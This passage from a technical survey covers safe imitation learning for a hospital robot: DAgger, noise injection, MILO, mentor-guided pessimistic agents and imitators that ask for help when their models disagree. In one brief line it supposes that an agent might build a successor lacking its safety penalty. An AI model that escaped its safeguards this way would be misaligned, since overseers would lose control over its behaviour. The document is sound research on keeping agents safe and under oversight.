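DAgger adds labels only in states that occur during training. If floods affect one delivery in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that 200 training deliveries will include none. It would take about 3,000 deliveries to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Engineers can stage some unusual events, such as a wet floor or a blocked door, but they have to think of them first.

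An invented extension of the earlier hospital example illustrates how much this matters. The fallback took control in 14,000 states and failed in 1,445, of which 95 were familiar and 1,350 unfamiliar. Suppose 60% of the unfamiliar handovers involve places or positions that the ordinary hospital already has, and 40% follow a change in the world. If DAgger reduces the failure rate from 30% to 5% in the first group and has no effect on the second, and the handovers stay the same, total failures fall to 770. The failure rate while in control drops from 10.3% to 5.5%, but changes in the world now cause 70% of the failures, up from 37%.

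Some states are too dangerous to visit even for training. A driver who supervises the robot near a staircase will take over before it reaches the edge, so the training data has no labels from the edge itself. A fallback that later works unsupervised may go past the point where the driver always stepped in. Even labels from beyond that point would not necessarily help. Chang and colleagues point out that interactive methods such as DAgger cannot provably avoid covariate shift if the expert cannot recover from the learner's mistakes.

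The demonstrator may also be unsure what to do. DAgger's original analysis assumes that the demonstrator can give a reliable label in any state, but a driver who has never seen a flooded corridor might say "stop" one day and "reverse" the next. Sekhari and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the margin, the gap in probability between the demonstrator's two most likely actions. If a driver says "stop" 95% of the time and "reverse" 5%, the margin is 0.9, while a 55% to 45% split gives a margin of 0.1.

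In the simplest case they analyse, the margin never falls below some minimum, and their bound on the number of labels grows as one over the square of that minimum. Lowering the minimum from 0.9 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by 81. Asking repeatedly is still much better than relying on recordings alone, which they prove can require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the task when demonstrators are noisy. But repeated questions reveal only what the driver would usually do in a flood, which may not be the right thing.

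Labeling is also harder when commands are continuous. Lemmel and colleagues note that people are poor at specifying a whole set of joint movements through a remote-control interface, and cannot do it as fast as a robot chooses actions. A driver may know that the robot should back away from the water but still give a bad label for the wheel speeds.

### Adding noise to demonstrations

DART, a 2017 method, provides some of DAgger's benefit without asking anyone to label the imitator's mistakes. It adds random noise to the demonstrator's commands, as in the recordings that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analysed, but adjusts the noise to resemble the imitator's own errors. If the imitator tends to get the steering wrong but not the speed, most of the noise should go into the steering.

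DART still requires the demonstrator to control a robot that keeps misbehaving, and engineers have to guess how large the imitator's final errors will be. Wang and Kantor's Policy-Calibrated DAgger estimates the noise afterwards, from clean recordings. It first compares the imitator's predicted actions with the recorded ones, which gives a covariance matrix Σ that describes the pattern of the errors. It then simulates runs in which the imitator is partly guided back to the recorded path, and uses them to estimate W, how far the imitator would stray with no guidance. The final noise has covariance

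**Σ′ = (‖W‖² / tr Σ) × Σ**

where tr Σ is the total variance in Σ. The formula keeps the pattern of the errors and rescales their total variance to ‖W‖². The method then shifts states in the recordings by random amounts drawn from this noise, and labels each one with a smooth movement back to the recorded path.

On the flat arm, this raised success after five rounds from 87.3% to 89.3%, with no additional demonstrations. The average gain over HG-DAgger across the five rounds was 2.8 percentage points. The best fixed amount of noise did about as well, but it took a search to find and shrank as the imitator improved. The largest amount tested helped in the first round but reduced success to 84.8% by the fifth. In the engine room, where HG-DAgger had not helped, calibrated noise raised success to 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points.

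These synthetic corrections are reliable only near a recorded path, where simply moving back is likely to be right. In the engine room, Wang and Kantor changed the recorded joint positions but reused the original camera images. The same method could show the hospital's imitator how to return to the middle of a dry corridor, but it could not produce images of a wet one, because it adds noise only to the joint positions.

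### Penalising disagreement

MILO, Chang and colleagues' method for imitating an expert from very few examples, trains its world models on a large set of mediocre recordings. It then chooses the policy π that minimises

**max over f of { E_π[f + b] − E_D[f] }**

Here f is a candidate cost function, E_π is the average over the states and actions that the world model predicts for π, and E_D is the average over the demonstrations. Taking the maximum over f finds the cost function that best separates the imitator from the demonstrator, so if the maximum is small, the two behave alike. The penalty b is the largest difference between any two models' predictions, so a policy that enters poorly covered states scores badly even if its predicted behaviour there looks like the demonstrator's. In tests on two simulated robots, MILO generally did worse without the penalty.

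The large dataset doesn't have to cover every state, only the ones the expert visits. With high probability, MILO's extra cost over H steps is at most

**8H² × E[min(σ, 1)] + 2H × √(ln(2|F|/δ) / 2n)**

where σ is the world model's error, averaged over the expert's states and actions, |F| is the number of candidate cost functions, n is the number of expert examples, and δ sets the permitted chance of failure. More mediocre data shrinks the first term if it covers the right states, and more expert data shrinks the second. The bound is very demanding. Over 100 steps, keeping the first term below 5 requires an average σ of about 0.00006.

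σ is an average over states the expert visits from the usual starting point, which is an important limitation for a fallback. MILO can help an imitator stay in covered states, but a handover may begin outside them. In the flooded corridor, every action might carry a large penalty. The policy with the lowest total penalty could still be good if it takes the robot out of the water by the shortest route. But that depends on the models correctly predicting which movements lead back to dry floor, and the robot is using its fallback because those models' predictions conflicted too much to settle on a plan.

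## Can the agent ask a human when its models disagree?

When the world models disagree and the imitator has nothing relevant to copy, the hospital robot could ask the driver what to do. DAgger collects the driver's answers for later training, but with a live request the robot gets an answer while it is still in the difficult state. The robot then has to judge which questions are worth the driver's time.

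### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with a human mentor. The agent weights each world model by its prior plausibility and its fit to everything observed so far. It then takes the highest-weighted models until their combined weight reaches a fraction β of the total, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across them.

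Like other worst-case rules, this one needs no default, and it would turn the robot back from the flooded corridor. But a pessimistic agent doesn't experiment, so it would never find out that an action it avoids is harmless. Unrestricted exploration is dangerous too. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore leaves exploration to the mentor.

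The agent uses learned models of the mentor to decide when to ask. At each step it draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and calculates X, the value of following that mentor model in that world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan. It asks the mentor when X is greater than Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, or when Y is zero. Suppose Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, Y is 0.3 and the draw gives an X of 0.8. The agent then has a 25% chance of asking.

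These mentor models imitate the driver, but they never choose an action. If one wrongly predicts that the driver would drive into the water, X will be low and the robot may miss a chance to ask. If it does, it follows its own most cautious plan rather than the model's wrong prediction.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. Take a world model identical to the true world, except that every reward after E is zero. Nothing the agent observes before E can count against this model relative to the true one. As long as it is among the leading models, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or asks the mentor. This gives:

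**Chance of ever causing E first, without the mentor ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)**

Here w is the prior weight of the true world and c is the altered model's weight relative to it. If the alteration takes ten bits to describe, c is about 1/1,000. If w is 0.01, keeping the chance below 1% then requires β to be about 0.9999999. Nobody has to define the catastrophe in advance, but a program must be able to recognise it within the computing limits of the agent's world models.

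Untestable hypotheses of this kind make an ideal Bayesian imitator unreliable in novel states. Here they make the agent cautious, sometimes too cautious. *Safety cases for Pessimism* points out that the agent can't act at all if every action could plausibly end badly, and that more training data helps by showing that some actions turned out fine. Cohen concedes in a forum post, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that the agent is intractable and may not be very useful when it is pessimistic enough to be safe.

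The April 2026 paper *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* simplifies the design and removes the mentor models. Its agent maximises expected reward in the ordinary way. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world models allow for a large penalty, −L, that never actually occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. When the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a real mentor takes over. If the agent assigns probability p to permanent disaster, that value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so with an L of 999, a p of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover.

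Unlike the 2020 paper, this paper proves a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor. It also proves that a large enough L stops the agent from being the first to cause any event that a short program can recognise. If the program is ten bits longer, L must be about 1,000 times larger, and the paper's upper limit on the expected number of emergency handovers grows in proportion to L.

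The agent also hands control to the mentor at random in order to learn, and these handovers become rare very slowly. At step t it starts one with probability t^(−1/3), and the length of each grows with the logarithm of t. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, the mentor still has control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 26% after a billion. This schedule is better suited to a proof about long-run behavior than to practical use in a place like a hospital. The agent is also uncomputable, avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and might build a successor that lacks the imaginary penalty.

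### An imitator that knows when to ask

The hospital may still want a learned copy that can act by itself most of the time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe one that acts only as far as its models of the demonstrator agree. It gives each demonstrator model a weight and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator chooses an action. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator then follows this rule:

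**P(take action a unaided) = the lowest probability that any leading model gives to a**

**P(ask) = 1 − the sum of these lowest probabilities**

Of the two earlier hypotheses about the hospital driver, model A, "the driver stops for obstacles", has eight times the weight of model B, which adds "and for anything odd about the floor". B therefore has a ninth of the total weight, which is above an α of 0.1, so both models are leading. They contradict each other in the flood, and each action has a probability of zero under one of them. The lowest probability for both actions is therefore zero, so the imitator always asks.

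Real drivers vary, so suppose that the models give probabilities instead.

| Action in the flood | Model A | Model B | Imitator unaided | Overall, if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Slow down | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Stop | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Ask | – | – | 0.85 | – |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.15, so the robot asks the driver 85% of the time. If B is right, the robot drives on in about 9% of cases, either by its own choice (5%) or because the driver tells it to (5% of the 85%). An imitator that sampled from the two models would drive on in 81% of cases. If the driver answered "stop" twice, A's weight would fall to about half a per cent. A would no longer be a leading model, and the robot would follow B without asking.

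The result depends heavily on α. If α were 0.2, B would have too little weight to be considered, and the robot would follow A into the water without asking a human.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays among the leading models for the imitator's whole life with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true demonstrator's prior weight. In the example w is 1/9 if B is right, so an α of 0.1 guarantees only a 10% chance. An α of 0.0001 guarantees 99.9%, but a smaller α means more questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, then:

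**Expected total of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³**

The total is finite, so questions must become rare. But with three actions and an α of 0.0001, the limit on the total is about 7 × 10¹⁴, and it grows a thousandfold each time α is divided by ten.

In the paper's toy example, the imitator asked for help far less often than the theorem allows. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the chance of a "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible travel agents. A client quits when the recommendations become at least 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

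If every model starts with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be informative about a run of this length. The figure of 487 also makes the imitator look slightly better than it was, because no client needs a recommendation on five-eighths of the steps. When there was a decision to make, the imitator asked about 4% of the time. More importantly, the true travel agent was on the list of models, and the same three clients kept coming back at random. The example shows that the imitator can learn an unknown person's habits by asking few questions, but it doesn't test what happens when the world changes.

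### Mistakes the demonstrator rarely makes

A careful driver might enter floodwater once in a billion trips, but an agent that learns from this driver should not do so as often as once in a hundred.

Cohen raised this problem in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that introduced the imitator. Vanessa Kosoy, the AI alignment researcher who developed "delegative reinforcement learning", had noted that it also asks for help when plausible models disagree. Cohen asked whether anything in that algorithm limits the agent's chance of falling into a trap that the adviser falls into with probability 10⁻⁹. Kosoy confirmed that nothing does, because the proof assumes that the adviser never takes an unsafe action. Kosoy added that the proof extends easily to advisers who sometimes take unsafe actions, if they are far less likely to take an unsafe action than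 an optimal one. Engineers would need to know both probabilities to get the best guarantee.

The two methods have different aims. Kosoy wants the agent to do nearly as well as possible, even if the adviser doesn't, and says that this requires stronger assumptions. To outdo its adviser, an agent must be willing to regularly take actions that the adviser rarely takes. If the driver takes an excellent shortcut once in a thousand trips, the agent should learn to take it every time, and it needs a way to tell the shortcut from a rare blunder.

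An imitator can stay closer to the demonstrator's own frequencies. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator, it is also unlikely under the imitator, as long as the true demonstrator stays among the leading models and events don't depend on which of the two chose an action. For an event with a very small probability p under the demonstrator, their limit over t steps is roughly:

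**t² × |A| × (24/w + 12) / (α × ln(1/p))³**

This falls very slowly as p shrinks. With three actions, a w of 1/9 and an α of 0.0001, the limit over 100 steps drops below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10^(−824,000), so it isn't useful for a one-in-a-billion mistake.

The imitator's rule gives a much better limit for short spells. While the true demonstrator is among the leading models, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action unaided. Asking can add at most the demonstrator's probability of that action again. Each step therefore at most doubles the chance of any sequence of actions, so an event with probability p under the demonstrator has a chance of at most 2ᵗp over t steps. In a ten-step spell, a one-in-a-billion mistake has at most about a one-in-a-million chance. Over hundreds of steps the limit grows too large to be useful, and a theorem like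 the published one is needed.

### How many questions, and about what?

Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* also question whether the number of queries could ever be practical. Suppose the list contains 1,000 wrong models, each of which predicts the driver perfectly except in a different corridor. Every corridor produces a disagreement, and each answer eliminates only one model, so the robot needs 1,000 answers. A realistic list would be astronomically longer.

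Cohen replied that most wrong models fail early and in large groups. If each answer eliminates half the remaining weight, 20 answers reduce it by a factor of about a million. The models that require the most questions are those that predict well for a long time and then each fail at a different time. Kosoy sketched a variant for a perfectly consistent demonstrator in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of these models' total weight to the true model's weight. Another commenter thought this ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean more questions than any human could answer, but nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the ratio.

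All these results assume that the true demonstrator is on the agent's list of models. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. The assumption matters most in novel states. Suppose every leading model predicts that the driver would go straight on in a flood, when the driver would actually stop. Because the models agree, the robot drives on without asking. If the true demonstrator were on the list with enough weight, the robot would ask.

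Exact Bayesian inference over such a list is also intractable, so engineers would probably use an ensemble of neural networks. One commenter objected that networks trained in similar ways may make the same errors. Cohen agreed and said the result solves the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

### Asking because a state is unfamiliar

A robot could avoid this inference by measuring how far its situation is from those it has already asked about. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent aims to keep the product of these probabilities close to the mentor's. It never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

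Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, an agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the proportion of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero, even if its mentor would never cause one. For example, a line might be divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 20,000, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Over a million steps at random points on the line, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

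They escape this result with two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, which rules out a separate arbitrary answer for every section. The second is local generalisation, meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

**|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′**

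Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, μ is the chance that an action avoids catastrophe, and L is a constant that the agent doesn't need as an input.

The algorithm predicts the mentor's action from the answers so far, and occasionally asks at random to keep its predictions accurate. Before acting, it finds the nearest input at which the mentor, when asked, chose the action it is about to take. If that input is too far away, it asks the mentor again. This distance check keeps mistakes small in the rare cases where the predictions are wrong. As the planned number of steps, T, grows, both the rate of asking and the total extra risk compared with the mentor fall towards zero.

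*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to an agent that must also earn reward, in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. Here the agent's actions determine which states it reaches, so one bad choice can spoil everything afterwards. The agent runs a "default" algorithm that would work well if no mistake were catastrophic, and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar states. Over time, both its average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero.

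These are strong results, but progress can be very slow when describing a situation takes many numbers. With n numbers, the 2025 limit on the rate of asking shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving the limit takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about 4 million times as many if n is 10.

The robot also needs a measure of distance that separates a flooded corridor from a dry one. Position on a map alone can't do this. Plaut and colleagues make a similar point about X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot exceeds 3 mm, a description based on size alone will treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots as nearly the same. Their agent doesn't need to know the right description, but it must recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation, and the detectors used for robots that learn by imitation do this unreliably.

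### When nobody answers

In all of these proofs, the mentor answers immediately. But a hospital driver may be busy, asleep or out of radio contact, and many robots can face novel situations at once.

Suppose one driver supervises 200 robots, each robot asks a question every two hours on average, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The driver spends 50 minutes of every hour answering. If a power cut makes all 200 robots ask at once, the last one waits 100 minutes. Even if robots rarely ask questions on average, waits can be long, because the questions may arrive together in emergencies, when delay is most harmful. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* raised the same worry about AI systems in general, asking whether all the well-behaved ones might stop and wait at the same time.

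The robot needs something to do while it waits for an answer. If engineers have it act on the learned copy after a timeout, the copy again takes control in a state it has never seen. The cautious imitator may not be much better than an ordinary one. In the flood example, its unaided probabilities were 0.05 for driving on, 0.08 for slowing down and 0.02 for stopping. If the robot scales these up to total 1 and chooses without the driver, it drives on 33% of the time and stops only 13% of the time, although the driver would have stopped 80% of the time. The rule is safe because it leaves most of the decision to the person, and it has no good fallback when the person doesn't answer.

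The benefit of asking therefore depends on how often an answer arrives in time. In the earlier hospital example, the fallback took control in 4,500 unfamiliar states and failed in 1,350. Suppose the driver's answers would fail in 5% of those states, and the fallback takes over when an answer doesn't arrive in time. Failures would drop to about 338 if 90% of answers arrive in time, and to about 788 if half do.

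Engineers should also keep unanswered questions out of the training data. One commenter on the same post imagined an imitator whose demonstrator has died. Every question returns an empty action, so the imitator gradually learns to predict that the demonstrator would do nothing. A robot that recorded each timeout as "no command" could likewise learn to predict that the driver does nothing in floods.

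Asking can replace the imitator's guess with a person's judgement, but the robot still needs a safe way to wait for the answer. Waiting safely is easiest to arrange before the robot gets into trouble. If its models disagree about a stretch of corridor several metres ahead, it can stop on dry floor and ask. If nobody answers, the delivery will be late, but the robot will still be in a place where the imitator has hundreds of examples to copy. The robot would not get this warning if a pipe burst directly overhead.
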